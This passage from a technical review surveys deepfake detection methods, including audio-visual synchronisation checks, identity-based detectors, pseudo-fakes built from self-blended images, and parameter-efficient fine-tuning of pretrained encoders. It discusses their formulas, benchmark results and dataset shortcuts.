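−Σⱼ xⱼ log x̂ⱼ,

and the sum of these errors over the clip is the anomaly score. The calculation is easiest to follow in a simpler version that keeps only the most likely delay for each frame. Suppose the sound in an authentic clip is always three frames late. After a few frames, the network might give a further delay of three frames a probability of 0.9, which costs −ln 0.9 = 0.105 per frame, or about 5 over a two-second clip of 50 frames. If the delay in a fake jumps about and the network gives each new value a probability of only 0.1, the total is about 115.

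Feng and colleagues tested the real-only detector on FakeAVCeleb, which has 500 authentic celebrity clips and 19,500 fakes. Its AUROC averaged 94.5% over four kinds of altered video. They also trained five supervised detectors on FakeAVCeleb, each time leaving out the kind of fake being tested. The best, RealForensics, averaged 97.1%, and the other four averaged between 85.3% and 93.1%. The supervised results varied more between kinds of fake. One supervised detector that uses sound as well as video scored 99.7% on one combination of face swap and lip-sync but 55.4% on another, where the real-only detector scored 94.3%. On Korean clips from another dataset, KoDF, the real-only detector scored 86.9% after training on English speech, while RealForensics scored 93.6%.

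All four kinds of altered video, including the two with swapped faces, had been processed with the lip-sync program Wav2Lip. The test therefore provides little evidence about swaps that leave the mouth movements alone, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not well suited to those. Many of the fakes also had obvious timing errors. A simplified model that used only the size of the delays had an AUROC of 85.1% across all five categories of fake, compared with 90.0% for the full model. The fifth category, authentic video with a cloned voice, was the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 71.6%.

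Most later detectors start from AV-HuBERT, a network already trained on talking faces to represent speech and lip movements together. *Detecting Deepfakes Without Seeing Any* compares AV-HuBERT's audio and video features without further training. SpeechForensics also checks whether the two agree over time. AVH-Align adds a little training on authentic clips to bring the two closer together.

### The silence at the start of fake clips

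Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) introduced AVH-Align in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, after finding a flaw in two of the most widely used datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. The fakes begin with a very brief silence that the authentic clips usually lack, and this alone separates the two classes almost perfectly. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) broke FakeAVCeleb down by type of forgery and found the silence in every type with synthetic sound, which suggests that it comes from the voice-cloning software.

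Training rewards a supervised detector for using such a shortcut. If 95% of the fakes and 1% of the authentic clips began with silence, the silence alone would multiply the odds of a fake by 95, and learning to analyse lip movements would add little accuracy. The supervised version of AVH-Align had an AUROC of 99.2% on FakeAVCeleb and 100.0% on AV-Deepfake1M when trained and tested on the same dataset with the silence in place. These scores can't show whether the network learned anything about forgery. When Smeu and colleagues cut the silence from the test clips, supervised models that use sound did worse. Models trained only on authentic clips did not depend on the silence, because they had seen no fakes to associate it with.

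Silence can also be a sign of authenticity. In ASVspoof 2019, an audio-only speech dataset, authentic recordings have longer silences at both ends than fake ones, according to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026). A detector that had learned to treat silence as a sign of forgery would be wrong on this dataset.

Real-only training doesn't reward a detector for learning shortcuts, but irrelevant differences can still affect its score. If the authentic training clips almost never began with silence, a one-class model of sound could flag silence because it is rare. Differences between the authentic and fake files in a test set can also distort the result, however the detector was trained.

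### Fakes with better synchronisation

Newer generators have weakened the lip-sync cue. For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 volunteers in five languages and made about 380,000 fakes with 11 video programs and four voice cloners. Among detectors not trained on BabelFake, SpeechForensics, which was trained only on authentic clips, had the highest AUROC at 79.8%, and the best supervised detector reached 73.9%. Supervised training on BabelFake gave 97.4%, so the fakes still contain detectable evidence of manipulation.

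The average for SpeechForensics hides a wide range:

| Program and what it does | With a cloned voice | With authentic sound |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaLive, animates a portrait | 97.0% | 87.7% |
| LatentSync, alters the mouth | 82.3% | 49.3% |
| KeySync, alters the mouth | 67.1% | 43.8% |
| Four face-swap programs | not made | 63.6% to 80.2% |

When the sound was authentic, the detector performed at or below chance on fakes from the two lip-sync programs. People also had trouble, rating 67% of the LatentSync fakes with authentic sound as real or probably real, compared with 27% of those with cloned voices, though they saw only 30 LatentSync fakes with authentic sound. Detectors that ignore sound also did worse on the clips with authentic sound, which Segna and colleagues take as a sign that synthetic speech lowers the quality of the generated picture. The swaps were easier to detect than expected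 from the table of relations, presumably because the swapping programs slightly disturb the mouth even when they are supposed to preserve its movements.

The real-only version of AVH-Align did much worse, with an AUROC of 18.5%. It ranked most fakes as better aligned than the authentic clips. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-visual Pseudo-fakes* (Wei, 2026) reports a similar result on TalkingHeadBench, where AVH-Align scored 28.5%. Wei attributes this to the mismatch between picture and sound being less noticeable in these fakes. That would account for a score near 50%, but a score well below 50% means that authentic speech looks less synchronised than forged speech. This is plausible for lip-sync fakes, because the training of some generators, such as LatentSync, directly rewards synchronisation. The same reversal occurred with generator C in the first section,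 whose fakes were more typical than authentic faces.

That can't be the whole explanation, because AVH-Align also scored between 9% and 10% on two of the face-swap programs in BabelFake. A swap that kept the original mouth movements and soundtrack would score about 50%, and one that disturbed them should score higher. Something other than the forgery must have made the authentic clips look badly aligned. Frame timing is one possible cause, because volunteers recorded the authentic clips on their own devices, sometimes at uneven frame rates, and the swapping software then wrote new files.

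Wei addresses this by adding pseudo-fakes with subtle errors. The program takes an authentic clip and shifts either the face by two frames relative to the sound, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, or the sound by a few hundredths of a second. It also splices in similar-looking moments from elsewhere in the same video, so that picture and sound still agree but do not flow naturally. A classifier trained on authentic clips and these pseudo-fakes reached 77.8% on TalkingHeadBench, up from 28.5%, but the detector is no longer one-class.

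### Checking a claimed identity

A forgery with correct synchronisation may still fail to reproduce how a particular person moves and sounds. Early person-specific detectors needed hours of footage of each person they protected. *ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by learning from 5,120 other people how to tell individuals apart. The user supplies authentic videos of the protected person only at test time.

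ID-Reveal first describes the face in each frame with 62 numbers from a three-dimensional face model: 40 for shape, 10 for expression and 12 for the position of the head. A network then summarises about two seconds of these numbers as a point in a 128-dimensional space. Training should place segments of the same person close together and segments of different people far apart. If d is the distance between two segments, their similarity is S = −d²/τ, where τ is a constant. For each segment, the network computes

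p = Σ_same exp(S) / [Σ_same exp(S) + Σ_others exp(S)]

and minimises −log p. The first sum covers other videos of the same person and the second covers videos of other people. With one comparison of each kind, squared distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and the paper's τ of 0.08, p is 0.92.

The network could do well on this task by recognising the shape of a face, which doesn't help against reenactment because the fake has the right face. To prevent this, a second network generates sequences of the 62 numbers that combine one person's shape with another person's expressions, and the first network learns to reject them. This training raised the AUROC on reenactments by about three percentage points and made no difference on swaps. ID-Reveal is real-only but not strictly one-class, because it trains against artificial sequences, which are never turned into images.

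The main test used the DeepFakeDetection videos of 28 actors, plus 320 added reenactments. The reference videos always showed the actor in a different setting from the test video. The supervised detectors were trained on about 100,000 fakes, mostly face swaps, from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a Facebook competition whose winning entry was Seferbekov. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | Swaps, light compression | Swaps, heavy compression | Reenactments, light compression | Reenactments, heavy compression |
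|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-Reveal | 96% | 94% | 87% | 90% |
| Seferbekov | 98% | 67% | 77% | 47% |
| Xception | 93% | 63% | 74% | 48% |

Heavy compression destroys the fine detail that supervised detectors rely on but leaves head movements and expressions mostly intact. With light compression, ID-Reveal had no consistent advantage on face swaps. On Celeb-DF it scored 84%, while an Xception network trained on FF++ scored 88%. The fixed distance threshold ID-Reveal uses for yes-or-no decisions came from a comparison of four authentic videos and four fakes, so fakes played a small part in its design.

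POI-Forensics, introduced in *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022), adds the voice. It trains one network on faces and another on sound, using a loss of the same form as above and no fakes. At test time, the detector splits a video into three-second segments. For each segment, it finds the most similar reference segment and computes one similarity for the face, one for the voice and one for both together. Because some people vary more than others, it adjusts each similarity by subtracting the average similarity between the person's own reference videos and dividing by the standard deviation. The segment's score is the lowest of the three results, and the video's score is the average of its segment scores.

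If the standardised similarities of authentic segments follow N(0,1), a cut-off of −1.28 flags 10% of them, and the user can set it without any fakes. The 10% applies to a single similarity. If the three similarities were independent, the lowest would fall below −1.28 in 27% of authentic segments. Averaging over a video changes the rate again, so the user has to measure the actual false-positive rate.

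How well POI-Forensics works depends on what the forger changed:

| Change | AUROC | Fakes caught, with 10% of authentic videos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Face altered, person's own voice kept | 71.4% | 37.3% |
| Face altered, another person's authentic voice | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Voice altered, face authentic | 90.9% | 76.6% |
| Face and voice both altered | 97.5% | 95.6% |

Detection relies mostly on the voice. When the voice is authentic and belongs to the right person, including it gives worse results than using the similarity of the face alone, which gives an AUROC of 78.3%. Reenactments are harder to detect than face swaps, as they were for ID-Reveal. One three-second segment was enough to detect face swaps perfectly, but for reenactments the AUROC rose from 70% with one segment to about 80% with 20 seconds of video, and then stopped improving.

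The reference footage also has to be varied. Cozzolino and colleagues assume at least ten videos of about 30 seconds each. With a single reference video of any length, the AUROC never exceeded 84%, while 40 or more segments from several videos gave 92%. With enough references, POI-Forensics averaged 93.9% on heavily compressed videos from four datasets, compared with 84.0% for ID-Reveal and 71.4% for Seferbekov. It did worse on faces in profile, probably because most of its training videos show people from the front.

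Recent work keeps this division between general training and a reference set but changes what the detector measures. *CUPID* (2026) flattens the surface of the face into a texture map and learns from authentic videos of many people to reconstruct hidden parts of the map. The differences that remain after reconstruction also show a user which parts of a face look wrong. *MOTIF* (2026) returns to the movements of a three-dimensional face model and examines which descriptions of the face work best. Both use only the picture, so they can still be used when the soundtrack is missing or unrelated. *Referee* (Boo, Lee and Lee, 2025) reduces the reference to a single clip of the speaker and reports an AUROC of 99.4% on KoDF, which suggests that ten videos may not always be necessary.

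All of these detectors need authentic footage of the person, so they suit politicians and executives but not a stranger on a video call. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) therefore looks for unnatural patterns in a face's biometric measurements without any outside reference.

### DiffFake

DiffFake also does without a reference, by comparing a face with itself at different moments in the same video. Stamnas and Sanchez reasoned that lighting, skin and facial outline change in regular ways when a real person turns or smiles, while a composited face may change in ways that authentic faces do not. The detector has two parts, which they train separately:

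1. Make pseudo-fakes by blending altered copies of authentic faces, either over the whole face or only around the eyes, the mouth or the jaw.
2. Train an image classifier, EfficientNet-b4, to tell authentic faces from these pseudo-fakes. Then remove its final layer and keep the 1,792 features underneath.
3. Take pairs of frames from the same authentic video, with features A and B, and compute (A − B)² for each feature.
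4. Fit a mixture of three Gaussians to these squared differences.
5. For a new video, draw 30 random pairs from 40 evenly spaced frames and average their log-likelihoods. A low average indicates a fake.

The frames must be far enough apart for the pose or expression to change. Squaring the difference makes the order of the two frames irrelevant and gives more weight to large changes, so a difference ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

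DiffFake is real-only but not one-class, because its first two steps use pseudo-fakes. The AUROCs below are for versions trained on uncompressed FF++ videos and tested on other datasets.

| Detector | Celeb-DF | DeeperForensics | ForgeryNet | FaceShifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffFake | 76.1% | 91.0% | 83.7% | 92.5% |
| Same features, single frames | 74.0% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| Step 2 classifier alone | not reported | 85.5% | 79.8% | 87.6% |
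| Self-blended images | 85.6% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 94.0% |

On the last three datasets, the classifier from step 2 averages 84.3%. Replacing its final layer with a density model of single frames raises this to 86.8%, and comparing pairs of frames raises it to 89.1%. Most of the ability to detect fakes therefore comes from the features learned from pseudo-fakes. The choice of anomaly model also matters, since a one-class SVM averages 81.4% and an autoencoder 80.0%, both worse than the original classifier.

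Across all four datasets, DiffFake averages 85.8% and self-blended images 86.3%. DiffFake's figure may be slightly inflated, because Stamnas and Sanchez tried four ways of combining the features and reported the one that did best on these fakes. The worst of the four averaged 83.5%.

Compression is a greater problem for DiffFake than for the identity detectors. When Stamnas and Sanchez retrained and tested it on heavily compressed FF++ videos, it scored 78.5% on DeepFakes and 58.2% on FaceSwap. It cannot classify a single still image. They also expect it to perform poorly on videos generated from a text prompt or a starting frame, because its pseudo-fakes imitate blending, which those videos lack.

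## Making training fakes out of authentic faces

DiffFake and several detectors that judge one image at a time get most of their accuracy from pseudo-fakes. They differ in which forgery traces the pseudo-fakes imitate and in what the network is trained to learn from those traces.

### Self-blended images

In *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, Shiohara and Yamasaki set out to make training fakes that are hard to recognise. They expected generated faces to match the surrounding footage more and more closely, so a detector trained on crude fakes would soon be out of date. Composited fakes, they observed, tend to have misplaced facial features, a detectable mask edge, and differences in colour and in fine detail between the face and its surroundings. Their program produces all four traces from a single authentic image:

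1. Make two copies of the image. The "source" will supply the face and the "target" everything else.
2. Choose one copy at random. Shift its colours, brightness or contrast, and blur or sharpen it.
3. Resize the source slightly and move it a little, so that the features no longer line up exactly.
4. Locate 81 landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, and draw the tightest convex outline around them. The area inside is the mask.
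5. Bend the mask at random and blur it twice. This softens the edge and also shrinks or enlarges the mask, depending on which blur is stronger.
6. Multiply the mask by a strength r, which is 1 half the time and otherwise 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
7. Blend the copies using the formula in the first section, with the source as F and the target as B.
8. Label the result "fake" and the target "real", and train an ordinary classifier on both.

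Every self-blended image is therefore paired data by construction. Its authentic partner shows the same person with the same pose, lighting and background. Writing S for the source and T for the target, the difference between the two training images is

[M·S + (1 − M)·T] − T = M·(S − T).

The difference is zero wherever the mask is zero, so nothing in the background can reveal the label. Inside the mask, the difference can be very faint. If the source is 12 brightness levels lighter than the target and r is 0.25, the middle of the face changes by only 3 levels out of 255.

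The target serves as the authentic partner, so odd colours occur in both classes and only a mismatch within the image indicates a fake. If the untouched original were labelled "real" instead, the network could recognise many fakes by the altered colours of their backgrounds. The random choice in step 2 also makes the face sometimes blurrier and sometimes sharper than its surroundings. This makes the network more likely to learn the two-sided rule described in the example with generators A and B.

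Even with paired samples, a network could learn to rely on traces of the editing itself. For example, resampling the source in step 3 can leave a faint regular pattern in the face. Learning to detect that pattern would help only if forgers' programs leave a similar one.

Shiohara and Yamasaki tested the procedure by leaving out parts of it. They trained EfficientNet-b4 on authentic FF++ videos and measured AUROC on FF++ and three other datasets. These included FFIW, a set of YouTube videos that often show several people, and an early release of the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) dataset.

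| Version | FF++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC preview | FFIW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 99.6% | 93.2% | 86.2% | 84.8% |
| Step 2 alters only the target | 98.6% | 93.6% | 78.1% | 61.1% |
| Step 2 alters only the source | 99.4% | 76.6% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| No step 2 | 89.2% | 70.7% | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| No step 3 | 99.6% | 85.3% | 81.0% | 74.7% |

The full procedure has the best average, at 91.0%, while the other versions average between 82.8% and 85.7%. But leaving out the colour and sharpness changes gives the best result on FFIW, as well as the worst on Celeb-DF. Shiohara and Yamasaki concluded that different datasets require different clues because forgers made the fakes in them in different ways. A designer who has no fakes cannot know in advance which version will suit a new generator, so including every trace is a reasonable hedge.

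### Blending two people's faces

*Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* had already described how to make pseudo-fakes from the faces of two different people. For each authentic background image, the program searches other training videos for faces with similar landmarks and picks one at random from the 100 closest. It builds a mask from the background face, then deforms and blurs the mask. Finally, it adjusts the chosen face's average colour to match the background and blends the two faces.

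The network also gets a more detailed label than "real" or "fake". For each pixel, it has to predict

X = 4·M·(1 − M),

which is 0 where the mask is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 where the mask is 0.5. The result is a bright line along the edge of the pasted region, the "face X-ray". An authentic image has a black one. A hard-edged mask would give a black X-ray too, so the program always softens the edge.

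A small second network then classifies the image as blended or not from the predicted X-ray alone. During training, errors in the X-ray count 100 times as much as errors in this classification. Giving the X-ray errors no weight reduced the AUROC on FF++ from 98.5% to 94.5%. Leaving out the mask deformation reduced it to 93.9%, and leaving out the colour matching to 96.2%. The colour-matching result supports Shiohara and Yamasaki's preference for difficult fakes, since colour matching makes a blend less obvious.

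Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Self-Consistency for Deepfake Detection*, also blend two people's faces, with a program called the inconsistency image generator, or I2G. Their detector compares parts of an image instead of looking for an edge. It divides the face into 16 × 16 patches and predicts, for every pair of patches, whether both came from the same photograph. The correct answer for patches i and j is

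1 − |Mᵢ − Mⱼ|,

which is 1 if both are inside the mask or both outside, and 0 if one is inside and the other outside. Each image provides 65,536 such comparisons. I2G varies the shape of the mask so that the network does not simply learn the outline of a face, and varies the blending method because some methods remove more of the evidence than others.

The two kinds of pseudo-fake have different traces:

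| Trace | Self-blended image | Blend of two people |
|---|---|---|
| Mask edge | Yes | Yes |
| Colour or sharpness mismatch | Yes, added on purpose | Yes, if the two photographs differ |
| Misplaced features | Slightly | Depends on how well the faces match |
| Two identities in one head | No | Yes |
| Noise from two cameras | No, one pattern that the editing has disturbed | Usually |
| A generator's own pattern | No | No |
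| Flicker between frames | No | No |

In direct comparisons, detectors trained on self-blended images did better than those trained on blends of two people's faces. Two-person blends reproduce the identity mismatch of a face swap, but reenactments have no such mismatch. Xception reached an AUROC of 95.9% on FF++ when trained on two-person blends and 99.2% when trained on self-blended images. Most of the gap came from FaceSwap, where the scores were 89.3% and 98.8%. Both scores are far above Xception's near-chance result on FaceSwap after training on DeepFakes videos.

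Shiohara and Yamasaki also tried to separate the effect of using one face from the effect of altering its colour and sharpness. With EfficientNet-b4, two-person blends averaged 77.6% over five datasets, or 81.5% with the alterations from step 2. Self-blended images averaged 86.8%. Their lead over the altered two-person blends was largest on Celeb-DF, at 14 percentage points, but they did slightly worse on Google's DeepFakeDetection videos.

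Shiohara and Yamasaki suspected that poorly matched faces produce obvious fakes, from which the network learns little. But choosing from the 20 closest faces instead of the 100 closest raised the AUROC on Celeb-DF only from 69.4% to 71.4%, so poor landmark matching explains at most a small part of the difference. The network may also rely on the identity mismatch instead of the fainter traces.

The kind of label can matter as much as the kind of blend. A plain ResNet-34 classifier scored 78.2% on Celeb-DF with I2G's images and 87.0% with self-blended images. Zhao and colleagues' detector, which uses the same network and I2G images but adds the patch comparisons, scored 90.0%.

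### Predicting which part changed

Some designers train the network to identify an edit instead of deciding whether a face is real or fake. They expect the features it learns to be useful for finding forgeries.

In *UNTAG*, Mejri, Ghorbel and Aouada replace the background, mouth, nose, eyes or eyebrows of an authentic image with the same region from another image. A ResNet-18 learns to identify which region changed, if any. The researchers then freeze the network, fit a mixture of three Gaussians to its features for authentic faces, and treat features that are unlikely under this mixture as a sign of forgery. DiffFake has the same two-stage design, but UNTAG needs only one image.

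Both stages were necessary. A network trained only to separate spliced from unspliced images had an AUROC of 54.5% on FF++. Fitting the Gaussians directly to the images gave 54.9%, and combining the two gave 81.8%. On faces edited by StarGAN2, the figures were 18.2%, 65.5% and 91.1%, in the same order.

The absolute scores are less certain because the authentic test faces always came from the ForgeryNet dataset, while the fakes in four of the five tests came from other datasets. Those scores may partly reflect differences between datasets. In the fifth test, which used ForgeryNet's own fakes, the AUROC was 77.0%.

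SeeABLE makes subtler edits. Larue and colleagues divide the face into a 4 × 4 grid and alter one cell at a time. One type of edit changes colour, brightness or contrast, and the other changes sharpness, resolution or compression. Two types of edit across 16 cells make 32 possible edits, or 33 classes including "no edit".

The network turns each image into a vector of length 1. Training pulls this vector towards a fixed target for its class, called a prototype. The 33 prototypes are spread as evenly as possible, so the cosine similarity between any two is −1/32, where 1 means they point in the same direction. An additional loss gives the smallest penalty for naming the wrong type of edit in the right cell, and the next smallest for confusing the left and right sides of the face. For other errors, the penalty grows with the distance between the cells.

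At test time, SeeABLE applies the edits to the new face and measures how well the network recognises them:

score = Σₖ ‖hₖ‖ · (1 + sim(zₖ, pₖ)).

For edit k, hₖ is a list of features from the network, zₖ is the final vector and pₖ is the correct prototype. The length of hₖ is a rough measure of confidence. In an authentic face, the added edit should be the only irregularity, so zₖ should land near pₖ and the bracket should be close to 2. In a fake, existing flaws can interfere, and if zₖ lands on the wrong prototype, the bracket is 1 − 1/32, or about 0.97.

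Larue and colleagues call this an anomaly score, but their formula gives authentic faces higher scores. Anyone combining it with another detector's anomaly score has to reverse the sign first.

On FF++, the prototypes gave an average AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary classification loss. The location penalties raised it to 98.5%. Larue and colleagues also report a lead of more than 12 percentage points over OC-FakeDect, but the OC-FakeDect figures they list as AUROCs are the accuracies that Khalid and Woo published, so the comparison mixes two different metrics.

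### FADNet

The pseudo-fakes described so far imitate cutting and pasting. FADNet, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is also meant to detect faces that a generator made whole. Its program applies three to five disturbances to each authentic image, chosen from four groups:

| Group | Disturbances |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Regular peaks in the high frequencies, which hold the finest detail |
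| Structure | Local blending, patches of uneven sharpness, and a checkerboard pattern like the one some generators leave when they enlarge an image |
| Colour and texture | Shifted colour channels, local smoothing, sharpening or noise, and blocky noise |
| Compression | JPEG compression |

Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 10,000 authentic portraits from FFHQ and 10,000 pseudo-fakes that they had made from authentic faces in advance. The network ends in an evidential layer, which gives two numbers that cannot be negative: the evidence that the face is forged and the evidence that it is authentic. Adding 1 to each gives α₁ and α₂, and the uncertainty is

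u = 2 / (α₁ + α₂).

With no evidence either way, u is 1. With 8 units of evidence for "authentic" and none for "forged", u is 2/10 = 0.2. FADNet flags a face when u exceeds 0.691, which happens when the total evidence is below about 0.89.

This rule does not depend on which class the evidence supports. A face with 8 units of evidence for "forged" also has an uncertainty of 0.2, so FADNet would classify it as authentic. The method works only if training prevents the network from producing evidence for "forged".

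The loss does this with a penalty. Suppose a pseudo-fake has e units of evidence for "forged" and none for "authentic". The classification part of the loss is then 1/(1 + e), which rewards more evidence, but a second part adds a penalty of e. In a batch with equal numbers of authentic faces and pseudo-fakes, the classification part is averaged over twice as many images as the penalty, so together they contribute

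½ · 1/(1 + e) + e

for an average pseudo-fake. This is 0.5 when e is 0 and 1.25 when e is 1, and it keeps rising. The network does best by finding no evidence at all in pseudo-fakes. For authentic faces, the loss falls as evidence for "authentic" accumulates.

In effect, u measures how much a face resembles the authentic training faces rather than the pseudo-fakes. The loss does not guarantee high uncertainty for a new kind of fake. When Jiang and colleagues removed the part of the loss that controls uncertainty, accuracy fell to 50.0%, as it would if the network had collected evidence for both classes and the rule had accepted every face.

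Another term pulls the features of authentic faces towards their average, as in Deep SVDD. Removing this term reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 76.9%.

All four groups of disturbances contributed to the result on DF40, a benchmark with fakes from 40 programs. Average accuracy was 95.3% with all of them, 89.4% without the structural group, 86.3% without the frequency group and 83.9% without the colour and texture group. Leaving out JPEG compression lowered accuracy the most, to 78.7%.

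That drop raises the possibility that the detector uses compression as a shortcut. Self-blended training applies the same random compression to both images in a pair, whereas FADNet's program compresses pseudo-fakes to help mark them as fake. The authentic test faces are FFHQ portraits, like those used in training. If the DF40 fakes are more heavily compressed than these portraits, the detector could identify some of them by their compression alone. However, Jiang and colleagues found few false alarms after several common kinds of image processing, which is some evidence against this explanation.

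### BlenD

The most recent recipe based on self-blended images is BlenD, which Yermakov and colleagues introduced in the Alpha Blending study of May 2026. It leaves the blending procedure as it was and changes the authentic faces and the network:

1. Take 25,000 authentic faces from 50 different sources. They come from ScaleDF, a collection of 5.8 million authentic images and 8.8 million fakes, and BlenD's training uses none of the fakes.
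2. Find and align each face, enlarge the crop by a factor of 1.3 and scale it to 224 × 224 pixels.
3. Make one self-blended image for each authentic face during training.
4. Start from Perception Encoder, a large image network that has already learned general visual features. Train only its normalization layers and a new classifier, using the standard classification loss.
5. After up to 100 passes through the data, keep the version with the highest AUROC on a validation set.

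A normalization layer rescales the values inside the network to a standard range, then multiplies each by an adjustable number and adds another. Training these numbers and the classifier changes 106,000 of the network's 316 million parameters, or about 0.03%. The rest of the encoder keeps what it learned from a much broader range of images. Training took 20 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

BlenD averaged 91.3% on 15 test collections without training on any deepfakes. But fakes were used in model selection, because the validation set in step 5 contained 4,474 fake videos and 2,370 authentic ones. The fakes came from Celeb-DF++, FFIW and two versions of a dataset called DeepSpeak, and the 15 tests included other videos from these four collections.

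Choosing between trained versions of the network can rule out those that have become too specialised in self-blended images. It can also favour one that happens to do well on the generators in the validation set, but it cannot teach the network to detect a new trace. Someone with no fakes could not do this step.

Shiohara and Yamasaki used a stricter rule to choose which version of their model to keep. They measured each version on authentic validation videos and self-blended images made from them, then kept the latest epoch among the five best. FADNet is closer to BlenD in this respect, because Jiang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.691 by measuring accuracy on a validation set from DF40.

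### Assumptions about future fakes

Designers who edit authentic faces to make training fakes have to predict which flaws forgers' software will leave, and those predictions can become outdated. In 2018, FWA blurred authentic faces to imitate the low-resolution output of early face-swap programs. In the Face X-ray comparison, FWA's AUROC was 79.2% on the DeepFakes videos in FF++ but 53.8% on Celeb-DF, whose makers had reduced the visible flaws in their fakes.

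Even a change in blending method can make detection worse. The Face X-ray detector learned from blends made with the formula in the first section. It scored 99.5% on new blends of this type but 94.6% on Poisson blends, which adjust the pasted region so that its colours change smoothly across the edge. The equal error rate rose from 1.5% to 11.4%. The detector's performance did not drop in this way on blends made by a neural network.

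The choice of mask also reflects a guess about which parts of the face a forger will alter. *SAVe* (2026) uses separate masks for the whole face, the lips and the lower face, which suits lip-sync fakes. *Explainable Deepfake Detection with RL Enhanced Self-Blended Images* (2026) makes masks from all 15 combinations of the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth, as well as larger areas, and applies mild, moderate or severe edits. SeeABLE's grid covers the face evenly. On DFDC, Larue and colleagues measured an AUROC of 75.9% with the grid and 58.5% with a single mask over the whole face.

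Masks cannot be used to imitate a fully synthetic face. Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector scored only 69.1% on a set of 20,000 images containing FFHQ portraits and faces generated by StyleGAN. FADNet uses checkerboards and frequency peaks to imitate the traces a generator leaves, but a new generator may enlarge images differently and leave neither.

For TwinD, Yermakov and colleagues instead pass authentic face frames through an actual generator, which reconstructs them, and then put the authentic pixels back inside a random mask. The resulting fakes contain the generator's traces but otherwise match the authentic frames. However, the detector is no longer trained only on authentic faces, and its training depends on which generator the designer picks.

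## Training on matched real and fake videos

Supervised training uses actual generator output, so designers do not have to guess which flaws to imitate. But the fakes in a dataset can differ from its authentic videos in ways unrelated to forgery, such as the people and places they show, and a network will use those differences if they lower its loss. Many researchers therefore train on paired data, where every fake has an authentic original with the same setting.

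### GenD

GenD, which Yermakov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a useful example because it is so simple. It looks at single frames and adds almost nothing to an existing image network:

1. Crop the face in 32 frames of each FF++ training video, following the standard protocol, and save the crops at 224 × 224 pixels without further compression. This gives about 115,000 crops.
2. During training, flip, shift, blur, recolour or compress the crops at random.
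3. Pass each crop through a pretrained encoder and keep the 1,024 numbers that describe the whole image. Rescale this list to length 1 and call it z.
4. Feed z to a linear classifier, which gives the probability that the face is fake.
5. Train only the classifier and the encoder's normalization layers, a recipe that BlenD later adopted.

The encoder can be CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, or one of two networks from Meta, Perception Encoder and DINOv3. The loss has three parts:

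L = L_class + α·L_align + β·L_uniform.

L_class is the usual cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The other two parts act on distances between faces:

L_align = average of ‖z_a − z_b‖² over pairs of faces with the same label

L_uniform = log of the average of exp(−2‖z_a − z_b‖²) over all pairs.

For the CLIP version, α is 0.1 and β is 0.5. Because every z has length 1, the squared distance between two faces is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 for identical vectors and 2 for perpendicular ones. Alignment pulls all authentic faces toward each other and all fakes toward each other, and on its own it would be lowest if each class shrank to a single point. Uniformity counters this with a penalty that falls mostly on faces that are very close together, because the exponential is 1 for identical vectors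 but only 0.018 for perpendicular ones.

These two losses contribute little to the result. The table gives the mean AUROC over 14 datasets not used to train GenD. Each figure is averaged over five training runs.

| Encoder | Classifier only | Normalization layers too | Unit length and both extra losses too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.0% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Perception Encoder | 70.7% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
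| DINOv3 | 74.9% | 91.3% | 91.6% |

Training the normalization layers adds 14 to 20 percentage points, and everything after that adds less than one. The unmodified encoders evidently capture much of the evidence of forgery, but a linear classifier can't use it until training reweights their internal features.

In the same tests, Forensics Adapter and Effort, two CLIP-based detectors with more elaborate designs, averaged 88.4% and 88.5%. Forensics Adapter adds a second network to detect blending traces. Effort splits each of CLIP's weight matrices into a main part, which it freezes, and a small remainder, which it trains.

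Yermakov and colleagues also ranked about 60,000 test videos by the size of GenD's error and inspected the worst 300. Black people, Asian people and people with glasses appeared repeatedly among them. The team did not compare error rates between groups, but lists the narrow range of people in the training data as a limitation.

### How much of the encoder to train

GenD's designers compared several ways of adapting CLIP. BitFit trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W₀ frozen and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

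W = W₀ + s·AB.

The scale s is fixed. If W₀ is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, it has about a million weights. At rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so the correction has only 2,048 weights. The figures below are mean AUROCs over 13 datasets.

| What training changes | On its own | With unit length and both extra losses |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 57.9% | not reported |
| Classifier only | 76.1% | not reported |
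| Added constants (BitFit) | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Low-rank corrections (LoRA) | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Normalization layers | 90.8% | 92.1% |

Training all of the encoder's weights gave far worse results than keeping them frozen. Yermakov and colleagues attribute this to rapid overfitting, but the learning rate may also have contributed. It rose to 0.0003 in every GenD run, much higher than the rate normally used to train all the weights of a large pretrained network. Testing a range of learning rates would show how much of the drop in performance comes from full training itself.

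In the paper's main text, the researchers report that LoRA at rank 1 almost perfectly separated the training data within two epochs (passes through the data), and that its validation AUROC did not improve after the first. They conclude that normalization layers are the better choice. Yet in their supplementary table, LoRA has the highest score of any method used on its own. These findings are compatible if LoRA reached its best performance very early in training and the researchers saved that version.

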